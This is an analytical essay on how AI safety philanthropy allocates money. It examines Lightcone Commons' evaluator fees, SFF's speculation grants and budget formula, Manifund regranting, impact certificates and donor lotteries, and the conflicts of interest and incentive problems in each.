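Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 percent. Funders pay both on top of the grants, and those who distribute a lot pay lower rates. At the full rate, the evaluator who directed $5.2 million in the first round would have earned $104,000. Lightcone Commons tells new evaluators to expect at least 60 to 80 hours of work in their first round, which would make the fee more than $1,000 an hour. Many evaluators work much longer, and 300 hours of work for the same fee would come to about $350 an hour.

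An evaluator who persuades funders to move another $1 million through their fund or recommendations earns up to $20,000, whether or not the grants turn out well. The evaluator earns nothing extra for finding out that a favourite project is badly run, unless the discovery makes funders trust them more. An hour spent writing an attractive explanation of their strategy may therefore pay better than an hour spent calling an applicant's former colleagues.

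It also discourages evaluators from telling funders to keep their money. An evaluator who thinks a donor's last $1 million would do more good next year could lose up to $20,000 by saying so. Such a fee would have penalised SFF's 2021 recommenders for the money they returned. Lightcone Commons could remove the penalty by also paying the fee on money an evaluator advises a funder to hold back, though donors might object to paying for grants they never made.

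The fee also makes small grants less attractive to evaluators. They earn the same from directing $5 million to ten organisations as to a hundred, but a hundred take far longer to investigate. Lightcone Commons argues that many of the most effective grants are small, yet its fee discourages evaluators from looking for them. Evaluators could still do so because they care about small grants, or because funders admire people who find them.

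Other professions have had trouble with similar payments. The Association of Fundraising Professionals forbids its members to take a percentage of the donations they raise, partly because it could tempt them to put their own income ahead of the donor's interests. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers often reinforced client mistakes that were profitable for them, and pushed expensive funds even on clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

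One defense of the fee is that an evaluator earns the same rate on every project, whereas a financial adviser may earn more from one product than from another. Once funders have decided how much money an evaluator directs, the fee gives the evaluator no reason to prefer one applicant over another. It also gives able people a reason to do a job that few of them want. Habryka argues that philanthropic foundations rarely attract world-class evaluators, and Lightcone Commons expects the fee to pay better than almost anything else in the nonprofit sector, though not quite as well as industry.

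The alternatives also have problems. Hourly pay rewards slow work, and a flat fee pays a careless evaluator as much as a careful one. A share in the results would require someone to measure them. An evaluator who loses funders' trust will also lose fees in later rounds. People who want to move money towards their own causes already had a strong reason to persuade funders before anyone paid them. For someone who believes that $5 million could help prevent a catastrophe, another $100,000 for themselves may add little to that reason.

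This defence is fairly strong for an evaluator with other work and firm views, but weaker for one who comes to depend on the income. An evaluator who directed $5.2 million in each of four rounds a year would earn up to $416,000, and one who relied on that would find it hard to tell a large funder something unwelcome. A funder who uses their own employee as an evaluator can waive the fee or have it paid to the employer, but the employee's salary then depends on a single funder.

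### Grants that are easy to defend

*Legibility* is how easily an outsider with little time can check a project's merit or a recommender's reasoning. Both kinds matter to a recommender whose influence depends on trust. If a grant to a well-known policy group fails, the recommender can point to the group's staff and record, but they can point only to their own judgement if the grant went to an unknown researcher with a strange idea.

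Suppose a recommender can make five safe grants, each with an 80 percent chance of producing 1 unit of value, or five bold ones, each with a 10 percent chance of producing 20. Together, the bold grants would produce 10 units on average and the safe ones 4. But the chance that all five fail is 59 percent for the bold grants and 0.03 percent for the safe ones. A recommender who expects the funder to count successes will choose the safe grants. In 2021, Mowshowitz noticed this kind of caution in recommenders, who looked for ordinary, concrete wins, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that the projects most worth trying will mostly fail.

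Institutions also constrain grantmakers. In EA Funds' announcement that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was closing, Parikh admits to having gradually shaped which grants to consider around what its host could easily handle. Parikh calls this a reasonable choice for the host. The announcement also argues that full-time grantmakers seldom know any area deeply enough to develop conviction about promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". Without that conviction, a grantmaker has little reason to choose such an idea over a safer one.

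Applicants learn what recommenders find easy to approve. Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round lists ten things that would help an applicant get money, and warns that they are not what he would want applicants to do. Three of them are to apply at all, to ask for a lot of money and to have a credible case for spending it. He also advised applicants to:

- tell a standard story about their impact that fits an existing cause;
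- show enough competence, and enough commitment to that cause;
- know insiders, without becoming so close that they create a conflict of interest;
- avoid obvious potential harms and associations that make people uncomfortable;
- not be caught lying.

Mowshowitz gives the example of a group that promises to write AI policy papers explaining that safe choices are good but unsafe ones are cheaper. Recommenders tended to accept that this would achieve something. They treated promises to gain "influence" similarly, though he thought it unclear whether influence led to anything. By contrast, a vague remark that an applicant might not be competent could badly damage its chances.

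Knowing insiders helped applicants learn which funds existed and how to approach them, and a recommender who trusted someone who knew the applicant could save hours of checking. Mowshowitz, who has large disagreements with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, also thought that recommenders gave the benefit of the doubt to groups associated with it. Groups that used its name in their applications received most of the $9.6 million. Money was so plentiful that year that an applicant mostly had to avoid giving anyone a reason to say no. In 2026 an applicant needs more than an absence of faults, but recommenders also had more applications to read, which makes quick signs of quality more tempting.

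A reader of Mowshowitz's 2026 post on Lightcone Commons asked whether applicants should study what effective altruists usually fund, or whether that would count as gaming the system. Learning to describe good work clearly helps everyone, but applicants who change the work itself to resemble last year's grants may get more funding while doing less good.

According to a comment on the launch post for Lightcone Commons, SFF's 2026 software also used AI to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features of notes that had proved most useful in the past. This probably makes the notes easier for funders to follow, but it also makes a well-organised note a weaker sign of careful thought.

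In a science funding experiment, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals at a university, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The experiment doesn't show that the reviewers were protecting their reputations, and some may have found novel work harder to understand. A recommender with a few minutes per application would have at least as much trouble understanding it.

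There is still a good case for legibility. Suppose 5 percent of applicants are frauds, and a check of references and past work passes 90 percent of honest applicants and 20 percent of frauds. The share of frauds among those who pass falls to about 1.2 percent. The check also rejects one in ten honest applicants, often people with unusual backgrounds. A funder may reasonably accept that loss, especially for large grants. Mowshowitz considered the recommenders' reactions to warning signs a necessary filter against bad actors, though not a fair system of justice.

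Legible standards can also help outsiders. If recommenders ignored published work, finished projects and clear plans, they would have to rely more on personal connections. A researcher in a country with no AI safety community can publish a strong result but can't easily get to know a recommender. Mowshowitz made a related argument for explaining openly how to succeed in the S-process, because obscure rules would favour insiders.

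The effect on outsiders depends on which signs recommenders use. Anyone with the skill can build a working prototype, while a familiar employer or the right vocabulary mostly shows whom someone has worked or spent time with. Lightcone Commons asks applicants only four questions and lets them answer the main three in any form, so newcomers don't have to learn an elaborate format. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied, which could help people who haven't heard of the platform, if an evaluator has heard of them.

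### Copying earlier opinions

People can also follow the crowd even when they don't care about their reputation. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described what economists now call an *information cascade*. People decide in turn, and each can see what earlier people chose but not why. After a few have made the same choice, the next person sensibly gives more weight to those choices than to their own impression, so their decision and later ones reveal nothing new.

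Suppose recommenders judge a project one after another, each with an impression that is right 70 percent of the time, and the project is equally likely to be good or bad. The first two follow their own impressions. If they agree, the third and everyone afterwards should copy them, because two impressions outweigh one. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The group eventually settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time, however many people take part. If eleven recommenders wrote down independent judgements and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

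Mowshowitz reported such cascades in SFF's 2021 round, and they can also spread between funders. He fears that new donors will give their money to cautious regranting organisations that make "correlated mistakes". A group may then receive grants from five funders who each treat the other four's grants as evidence of the group's quality.

On Lightcone Commons, the first opinion on each application is a star rating from the platform's staff. A commenter on the launch post asked whether staff would check only that applications were clear and complete, or would judge impact by their own criteria and so direct a lot of the money. The ratings could direct money even if evaluators are free to ignore them. With hundreds of applications, many evaluators will start with those rated five stars, and a poorly rated project may never get the second opinion that would correct the first.

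The platform also plans to show evaluators past comments about returning applicants. A record of broken promises would be useful, but a comment based on a quick reading two years earlier could lead one evaluator after another to repeat its judgment. Hiding the star ratings from a few evaluators for a random selection of applications would show how much the ratings influence evaluators. It would also give some poorly rated projects a fresh reading.

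### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The people who know a project best often know its staff as well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises such ties among groups that test AI systems. Twelve of these groups belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a letter calling for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members belong to a network that grew on effective altruist money, and that the same names recur on their boards. The head of Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman discusses, used to run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and had also advised OpenAI. These groups evaluate AI systems rather than grant applications, but they draw on many of the same people and funders as AI safety grantmaking. Such overlapping careers make it hard for an outsider to find a judge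 with no ties to the people being judged, though they don't prove that anyone's judgement is biased.

One remedy is recusal, in which recommenders stay out of decisions about people they are close to. Mowshowitz would have recommended a grant to Lightcone Infrastructure in SFF's 2021 round, but the rules required him to recuse himself, which he said cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. He thought the recusal made sense but was not sure it was necessary. Habryka, who now heads Lightcone, was another recommender in that round. Mowshowitz had no doubt that he should recuse himself from decisions on another applicant, the Median Foundation.

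Recusal does the most damage to projects that few people understand. Suppose a project gets funded if at least one of six recommenders champions it. Five of them barely know the work, and each has a 10 percent chance of championing it. The sixth knows it well and has a 50 percent chance. The project then has a 70 percent chance of funding. If the sixth has to withdraw because they used to work with the founder, the chance falls to 41 percent. The recusal rule removes well-informed support along with favouritism.

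In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) tried to separate the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias at the US National Institutes of Health. Li found that reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Insisting on impartial reviewers could therefore make funding decisions worse. But Li studied reviewers whose own research was related to the proposals, and the bias might be larger among close friends or when a recommender would personally gain from a grant.

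Lightcone Commons relies more on disclosure, as with the evaluator who told funders about personal ties to people receiving about $2 million. Disclosure lets funders keep using the evaluator's knowledge, but it may not remove the bias. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When this was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt that people had been warned, and the people they advised did not correct enough for the exaggeration. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons have more to lose than strangers in an experiment, and colleagues who know the same applicants can contradict them. But a donor who reads that an evaluator is a founder's friend still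 has to guess how much to discount the recommendation.

Evaluators may also be raising money themselves. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) consists largely of an appeal by Balsa Research, a policy group he helps with fundraising. Balsa hoped to raise $650,000, compared with about $100,000 in a typical year. The same post introduced his views on Lightcone Commons and his suggestions for donors. He discloses the connection, and Balsa mainly works on US shipping law, so it doesn't compete directly with most AI safety applicants. But an applicant who wants his support might think it wise to be generous to Balsa, even if he would never want that.

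Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the platform, lives partly on donations, and a reader of Mowshowitz's post on the launch pointed out that it always seemed close to bankruptcy. Evaluators on the platform can recommend any organisation, including Lightcone. Habryka chooses most of the evaluators, serves as one, and runs Lightcone, which collects the 3 percent fee. An evaluator who thinks Lightcone's projects are a poor use of money therefore has some reason to keep quiet. Funders can protect themselves by bringing in evaluators who don't need Habryka's approval. A steady income from fees could also help by making Lightcone less dependent on grants from the people who use its platform, but it would also give Lightcone a stronger reason to keep the volume of grants high.

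These roles overlapped again when the LTFF closed and sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Habryka was one of the LTFF's managers, and both he and Parikh were evaluators on the platform. In EA Funds' announcement, Parikh argued that the fund's managers should help decide where the last of the money went because donors had trusted their judgement. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid any perception of a conflict. The contribution was at most $2.8 million, so the fees would have been at most $140,000.

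A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought fees mattered less than which projects would get the money, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Parikh's argument is a good answer to donors who gave because they trusted these particular managers, since the managers' friendships were always part of the arrangement. It is a weaker answer to an applicant whom none of the managers knew. Such an applicant benefits from the platform's other evaluators, who can recommend a project that the LTFF's managers overlooked, but only if one of them has time to read about it.

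## Grants made first and judged later

A round of the S-process takes six to eight months, which is too long for a researcher whose savings are running out or a group that may lose the person it wants to hire. So SFF also gives budgets to individual *speculators*, who can each approve speculation grants. The recommenders in the next round judge what the speculators funded, and SFF raises or lowers each speculator's budget based on those judgments.

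The programme started in 2022 with about 20 people and $4 million. Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, describes being invited to give $200,000 to charities "in any way I see fit". By February 2025, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about 40 speculators had roughly $20 million in total, all of it from Tallinn. A grant can come as little as a week after the request. The speculators never hold the money. Each budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that these grants are individual choices and may not match the fund's own long-term vision.

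### How SFF refills a speculator's budget

When a round ends, the software estimates what each speculation grant was worth, using the recommenders' curves. It measures value on a scale where the best dollar that Tallinn funds in the round is worth $1. If the speculator is also a recommender, the software ignores their curves when it values their grant. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for refilling all the budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of the grants:

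new budget = old budget − *y* + *S* × *v*/*V*

Here *y* is the size of the grant, *v* is its value on this scale, *V* is the value of all the speculation grants together, and *S* is Tallinn's total.

In SFF's own example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The grant is worth $33,000 according to the recommenders' curves, and Tallinn sets *S* at three times *V*. Alice gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. At that rate, her budget grows if the average dollar of a grant is worth more than a third as much as the best dollar in the round.

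The formula favours small grants because curves usually fall as funding rises, and SFF values a speculation grant as if it supplied the first dollars a group received. Suppose the value of a dollar to each of four groups falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over $200,000. A speculator who gives $200,000 to one group makes a grant worth $100,000. If they give $50,000 to each of the four, the grants are together worth $175,000.

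The formula also doesn't account for *counterfactual impact*, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose Alice gives $50,000 to a famous group that would have received $500,000 in the round anyway. SFF deducts her grant from the recommendation, so the group still gets $500,000, with a tenth of it arriving some months early. Alice earns as much as she would for finding an unknown group that recommenders value equally highly, which would take her much longer. SFF does tell speculators they may back projects the round is unlikely to value, if they accept a smaller budget afterwards.

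A commenter on the announcement *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* raised a more serious problem. If the value of a grant can't fall below zero, speculators who want larger budgets have a reason to gamble on projects that may do great harm. Suppose a speculator puts $50,000 into a project with a 10 percent chance of looking twenty times as valuable per dollar as anything else in the round, and a 90 percent chance of making things worse. The other speculators' grants would normally be valued at $300,000 in total, and Tallinn has set aside $1 million. If the gamble succeeds, the project sets the top of the scale, so the value of the other grants falls to $15,000, while this one is valued at up to $50,000. The speculator then receives as much as $769,000 of the $1 million. The average return on the $50,000 is therefore up to $77,000, no matter how much harm the project is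 likely to do. The commenter added that speculators gain most when they expect everyone else to refuse a project, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

The incentive is weaker in practice. Speculators can't spend their budgets on themselves, and most presumably want bigger budgets to do more good. SFF also says its rules aren't binding and that it might change them if it notices problems. But the recommenders usually judge a grant within a year, and some harms take longer to appear.

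### The gate to the rounds

A speculation grant comes with a place in the next round, which may matter more to many applicants than the money. SFF's 2024 table of recommendations lists 71 projects that already had speculation grants. Of these grants, 42 were for $20,000 or less, including 21 for exactly $10,000. Longview Philanthropy received $10,000 before being recommended for $522,000 in the round. A $10,000 grant does little to help an organisation through a few difficult months, but it ensures that recommenders will at least skim the application.

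Speculators have until two weeks after the application deadline to admit an applicant (6 May for the 2026 Main Round, whose deadline was 22 April). They can also move an application to a themed round if they think it has a better chance there. Any one of about 40 speculators can admit an applicant, so an unusual project needs to convince only one of them. However, the formula doesn't penalize speculators for ignoring a good application, although it shrinks their budget for a bad grant. The recommenders will probably never evaluate an ignored application, so nobody will learn of the mistake.

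Some speculators run groups that have received speculation grants. Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure got $420,000 in 2024, and Soares's MIRI got $215,000 in 2025. Speculators are supposed to tell one another about their decisions, which gives colleagues a chance to object, but SFF's tables don't show who approved which grant.

Lightcone Commons has dropped the requirement, so its evaluators can consider any application. They still have to decide which ones to read, and the platform's star ratings may help them choose, as speculators do at SFF.

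### How far the rounds agreed

By the 2024 round, speculators had advanced about $4.84 million to groups that were later recommended for funding in that round. Of this, $0.85 million, or 18 percent, was above the amounts recommended for those groups. The table compares this with the rounds before and after, using figures from SFF's announcements.

| Round | Speculation grants to listed groups | Amount above the recommendations | Share |
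|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $3.70m | $1.73m | 47% |
| 2024 | $4.84m | $0.85m | 18% |
| 2025 | $7.67m | $0.59m | 8% |

The figures are weak evidence that speculators predict the rounds well or are getting better at it.

Most applicants without speculation grants never reached the recommenders, so the speculators' choices can be compared with very few other applicants. Even if the speculators had picked applicants at random, the recommenders would still have chosen mainly from those picks.

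Recommenders could also see the earlier grants and may have treated them as a sign of quality. Some had probably made a few of those grants themselves. Four of the six recommenders SFF named in 2024 and five of the nine it named in 2025 are on its list of speculators. The software leaves out a speculator's own curves when it refills their budget, but those curves still influence the recommended amount.

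Small grants are very unlikely to fail the test, because a $10,000 grant counts as fully endorsed if the round recommends $10,000 or more, which is very little by SFF's standards. The rounds also grew much faster than the speculation grants, which made it easier for recommendations to exceed what speculators had already given. The amount SFF's recommenders directed nearly quadrupled between the second half of 2023 and 2025.

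Giving more than the round later recommended does not reliably indicate bad judgement either. In 2023 speculators gave $577,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, and the round recommended only $60,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). But it also recommended $769,000 for the group from another funder, the Future of Life Institute, according to SFF. In 2024 more than half of the excess came from one laboratory at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 and was recommended $32,000. Without that grant, the share for 2024 would have been 9 percent.

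The most important gap is that SFF's tables list only groups that the recommenders chose to fund. If a speculator gave $50,000 to a group and the recommenders then recommended nothing for it, these figures leave out the grant. There may be many such cases. In the 2026 Main Round, recommenders supported 114 of about 200 applicants. If the usual 95 percent of applications came with speculation grants, they passed over more than 70 groups that a speculator had supported.

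Grants to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute suggest that some speculators don't simply try to please the recommenders. The institute received $260,000 in speculation grants before the 2024 round, in which the recommenders recommended $53,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that speculators then gave it $235,000 before the 2025 round, in which the recommendation was $85,000. Either someone was willing to lose part of their budget for a project they believed in, or the losses were too small to matter to them.

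SFF could test the speculators' foresight by admitting a random sample of the applications they had passed over and hiding all earlier grants from a few recommenders. If those recommenders valued the sampled applications as highly as the ones the speculators had funded, the speculators would be making grants faster but not choosing better applications.

### Insurance against a later refusal

Habryka used a version of SFF's system for Lightspeed Grants in 2023. Applicants who needed an answer in less than 60 days could ask for a *venture grant*, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*. SFF's speculators made these grants from their existing balances, and the organisers adjusted the balances later.

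In Lightcone Commons, any funder can give a budget to a *direct grantor*, who can make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget.

| The next round allocates | Grantor's budget gets back | Project receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
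| $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

This works as insurance for the project. Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 to spend the summer on an experiment and thinks the round is 60 percent likely to fund it. Without a direct grant, they would have to turn down other work and accept a 40 percent chance of earning nothing. A direct grant guarantees them the money and shifts the risk to the grantor's budget, at an average cost of $4,000.

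A grantor who keeps regranting the money that comes back can support far more than their original budget. A budget of $100,000 pays for about $250,000 of grants if 60 percent returns each time, and $1 million if 90 percent does. But a grantor who wants to make the budget last will choose projects that the round is almost certain to fund, and those projects need insurance least. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to reduce this incentive by adding to the budgets of people whose grants turn out very well, and by partly reimbursing grants that narrowly miss being funded. Each funder decides whether to do so, whereas SFF builds such rewards into its formula.

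The rule also spreads the cost of acting early. If the grantor's budget came from Funder A, and Funders A and B both want the project to have $10,000, the platform's usual rule splits the reimbursement between them. However, the project already has its money, so Funder B gains nothing by paying a share. If B drops the project from their list, the project is unaffected, but A's grantor loses B's contribution. This would be bad behavior by the platform's standards, but B could truthfully say that the project needed no more funding. SFF avoids this problem because Tallinn pays for both the speculation grants and most of what the rounds recommend.

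Funders can review each grant a direct grantor makes, have the platform's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. Habryka planned few direct grants for the first round, but the eventual aim is for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks of applying.

### Regranting without a later verdict

Other funders give people budgets for making grants, and the next budget doesn't depend on any formal judgement. The largest and shortest such experiment connected with AI safety was run by the Future Fund, which gave away the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 it offered budgets to more than 100 people, who by the end of June had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, an average of roughly $185,000 each. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many groups never received money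 they had been promised.

Tallinn responded by doubling the speculators' budgets. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees* understood the extra money to be an advance from SFF's next round, which would not itself grow. Speculation grants suited the emergency well because dozens of people could start reading applications immediately. FTX's collapse provides very little evidence about regranting as a method, because it was the funder that failed. It also ended the regranting programme before anyone could compare the regrantors' choices with those of the fund's own staff.

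Manifund started its programme the following year, with much smaller sums. It publishes every grant, usually with the regrantor's reasons. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants and spent nearly all of a $2.1 million budget. Half of these grants were for about $6,000 or less, and four grants of at least $100,000 made up a quarter of the money.

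Individual budgets range from $50,000 to $400,000, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, directed the most money in the latest cycle, about $450,000.

Speed is a large part of the case for the programme. Richardson says of Timaeus that Manifund's regrantors "weren't their bigger funders, but they were first". The published data gives the month of each grant but not the application date, so outsiders can't check how long applicants usually wait. The purposes of some grants suggest quick decisions. In October 2025, for example, one regrantor paid $500 for emergency travel to a conference, which a quarterly round could not have funded in time.

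An early grant can also change what somebody does next. Manifund gives the example of Rob Long, who was unsure whether to ask for the small amount of support he needed to study AI consciousness. The regrantor Joel Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do the research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose this example because it went well, and Long might have found another way to do the work.

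Some regrantors test their own grants when there is no round in which to judge them. Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, $20,000 in July 2025, another $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December. Becker could look at the work before each new payment. But the person judging the first grant had also made it, and may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

Regrantors also have to ask why a promising project still needs money. If several experienced funders have considered and rejected it, they may know something bad about it. This is the winner's curse again, and a regrantor who works alone has fewer colleagues to ask than an S-process recommender does. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", according to the public note, so the lack of other funding was not a warning sign.

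A popular group can attract several regrantors at once. In February 2026, five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research organisation, in amounts from $5,000 to $200,000. Nanda, who gave the most, had asked Forethought to apply. Manifund has no rule for how regrantors should split the funding, so a regrantor can wait for others to provide it, though everyone can see who has given what.

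### Buying success after the fact

*Retroactive funding* pays for work that has already succeeded. Its supporters argue that funders can judge finished work more accurately than proposals, and that the prospect of payment will persuade others to cover the early costs. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two AI safety researchers, tried the idea in 2015 by offering to buy *certificates of impact* from people who had completed altruistic projects. A certificate represents the credit for a project. The project's founder can sell shares in the certificate to investors at the start, and the investors hope to resell them to a philanthropist later.

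Suppose a group needs $20,000 for a project, and a philanthropist will pay $100,000 for the finished work if it succeeds. An investor who doesn't know the researchers and puts their chances at 10 percent values the whole certificate at $10,000, so they won't fund the project. An investor who knows the researchers and puts their chances at 25 percent values it at $25,000, so they can provide the $20,000 and expect a profit. The philanthropist uses this investor's knowledge without needing to know who they are, whereas in the S-process the funder must first find such people and decide how much to trust them.

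The investor must also believe that the philanthropist will be there to pay. If *p* is the chance of success, *q* the chance that the buyer keeps the promise, *P* the price, *r* the yearly return the investor wants and *t* the wait in years, a certificate is worth

*pqP* / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

If the buyer has only a 70 percent chance of paying, the certificate in the example is worth $17,500 to the better-informed investor, and nobody funds the project. A two-year wait, discounted at 10 percent a year, lowers the certificate's value less, from $25,000 to about $20,700.

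Buyers have good reason to break a promise to pay for finished work. Their money can no longer improve it, and they could do more immediate good by supporting something new. If several philanthropists admire the work, each would prefer that another buy it. The remaining reason to pay is to encourage future investors, and a buyer who plans to give for only a year or two gains little from that.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), has tried certificates twice with Manifund. In 2023, people with forecasting projects sold shares in them to investors. Alexander had promised to act as the buyer, and when the projects were finished he judged them and paid for the results. The trial showed that founders, investors and a buyer could complete the deal, at least for small sums. It couldn't show whether the investors had chosen better than a grantmaker would have, because no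 grantmaker chose from the same list.

In the second attempt, in 2024, applicants whom ACX Grants had turned down could sell "impact shares" to the public. A passage from the blog, quoted on the wiki page *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, names five potential buyers: SFF, the following year's ACX Grants and three funds run by EA Funds. One of those three, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed about two years later. An investor who had bought shares in an AI safety project because it suited that fund then lost the most likely buyer.

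For legal reasons, the investors' profits had to go to charity. A good investor therefore gains only more money to give away, which makes a certificate more like a speculator's budget than a share in a company. This arrangement may attract people who care about the work, but it gives a busy expert little reason to spend a week studying a proposal.

Such markets also have few participants. Perhaps five people in the world know a new researcher's abilities well, and most of them may have a conflict of interest or no spare money. If only one wants to invest, the price reflects one person's opinion, as a direct grant would, but the market requires more paperwork. Investors also have to predict what the buyer will admire, which isn't necessarily what will reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If the buyer likes published papers, for example, investors will fund work that leads to papers.

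Harmful projects are harder to deal with here than in SFF's system. Investors don't pay for the damage a project does, so a certificate for a reckless project can have a high price even when the project is expected to do more harm than good. Buyers could avoid rewarding lucky gambles by promising to pay only what a project was worth in advance, counting everything that might have gone wrong. But they would then have to estimate what the risks were before the work began, which is the kind of judgement that retroactive funding was supposed to spare them. Investors would also still have a reason to fund a reckless project if they expected even one philanthropist to pay for its success, even if all the others refused.

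### Donor lotteries

A small donor with $5,000 to give can't justify weeks of research, and hardly anyone will advise them individually. In a *donor lottery*, many such people pool their donations and draw one winner, who decides where all the money goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution.

Suppose 20 donors each put $5,000 into a lottery whose winner directs the full $100,000. Careful research would take $2,000 worth of time and make the donations do 20 percent more good. That improvement is worth $1,000 to a donor directing $5,000 and $20,000 to one directing the whole pool, so only the winner should do the research. Before the draw, each donor expects to direct $5,000 on average, the same as without the lottery. Each also expects to gain $1,000 from better choices while spending an average of $100 worth of time on research, because only one of the 20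 will have to do it.

Donors don't have to trust each other's judgement for the lottery to be worthwhile. The 19 losers may dislike what the winner does with the money, but on average each donor's views have as much influence as they would without the lottery. A donor who is wary of the others' choices can also reason that, without the lottery, the others would have given the same money with less thought.

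Timothy Telleen-Lawton, one of the smaller funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons, won an early donor lottery of about $46,000 among people interested in effective altruism. Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR AI, won $100,000 in the next lottery and published a report on his grants. He gave $70,000 to ALLFED and the rest to three other small organisations, looking mainly for groups that large funders might have overlooked. No one has compared the results with what the donors would have funded on their own. Winners who write detailed reports also probably did the most research.

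A lottery winner doesn't have to become an expert. A pool of $100,000 is large enough for Lightcone Commons, so a lottery would let donors who could never join the platform alone use its evaluators. They would then depend on which of them wins and whom the winner trusts, neither of which they can control.

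## What participants and records show about how the rounds run

Zach Stein-Perlman, a recommender in SFF's Main Track, published *SFF is very suboptimal* in July 2026, while the Main Round was still under way. He argued that the process was slow, unpleasant for recommenders and applicants, and dependent on software that nobody had properly tested. Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises the rounds, replied point by point. A second recommender from the round endorsed the whole post. Mowshowitz, who was also a recommender in the round, thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively.

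All the named witnesses have interests of their own. Stein-Perlman researches priorities for philanthropy aimed at the long-term future and used to run AI Lab Watch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $371,000 for that project in 2025, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. In his post, he hopes that SFF's funders will switch to Lightcone's new platform if it turns out much better. Ethan was defending a company whose main client is Tallinn. Mowshowitz had agreed to be a paid evaluator on Lightcone Commons. In 2024, SFF recommended $33,000 for his policy group, Balsa, all of it from the Freedom Track, where he was one of three recommenders. If the 2021 recusal rule still applied, the other two must have directed that money.

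### The complaint and the reply

Stein-Perlman estimated that SFF's grants achieve "probably over half" of the value that a better system would get from the same budget. If the true figure were 60 percent, a better system could do two-thirds more good with the same money. He based the estimate on past rounds, guesses about the current one and general reasoning about the process, before the funders had chosen any grants. He was also judging by his own values. Part of the gap came from disagreements with other recommenders and funders, which a better process might not settle in his favour. The estimate is an informed impression, but he explained where he thought value was being lost.

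He wrote that recommenders paid too little attention to how many months an applicant's money would last and to what other funders would do. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, is often happy for other donors to support projects it won't fund, but it pays the full budget of some groups. If SFF gives one of those groups $200,000, Good Ventures may give $200,000 less, and the group gains nothing. SFF's software did not draw attention to this, and nobody trained recommenders to look for it. He also thought several recommenders were predictably bad choices, and that many lacked experience or the information that professional grantmakers have about applicants.

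SFC's reply concentrated on the software, the workload and the form.

| Stein-Perlman's criticism | SFC's reply | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The software regularly deleted his changes | The edit log showed one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text; SFC would send him the missing text | Conceded, though four cases may not be "regularly" |
| Bugs at first made it impossible to finish skimming the applications | The known bug affected 3 of about 200 proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of the report | Conceded on a smaller scale |
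| Applicants must submit a second application for a speculation grant | It is part of the same form, and the question about urgency is optional | Mostly rebutted |
| SFF apparently doesn't interview its users | SFC does, and more interviews would be valuable | Rebutted |
| The form is far too long | A shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications | Disputed |
| Decisions take five months | Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May | Answered only for the early money |

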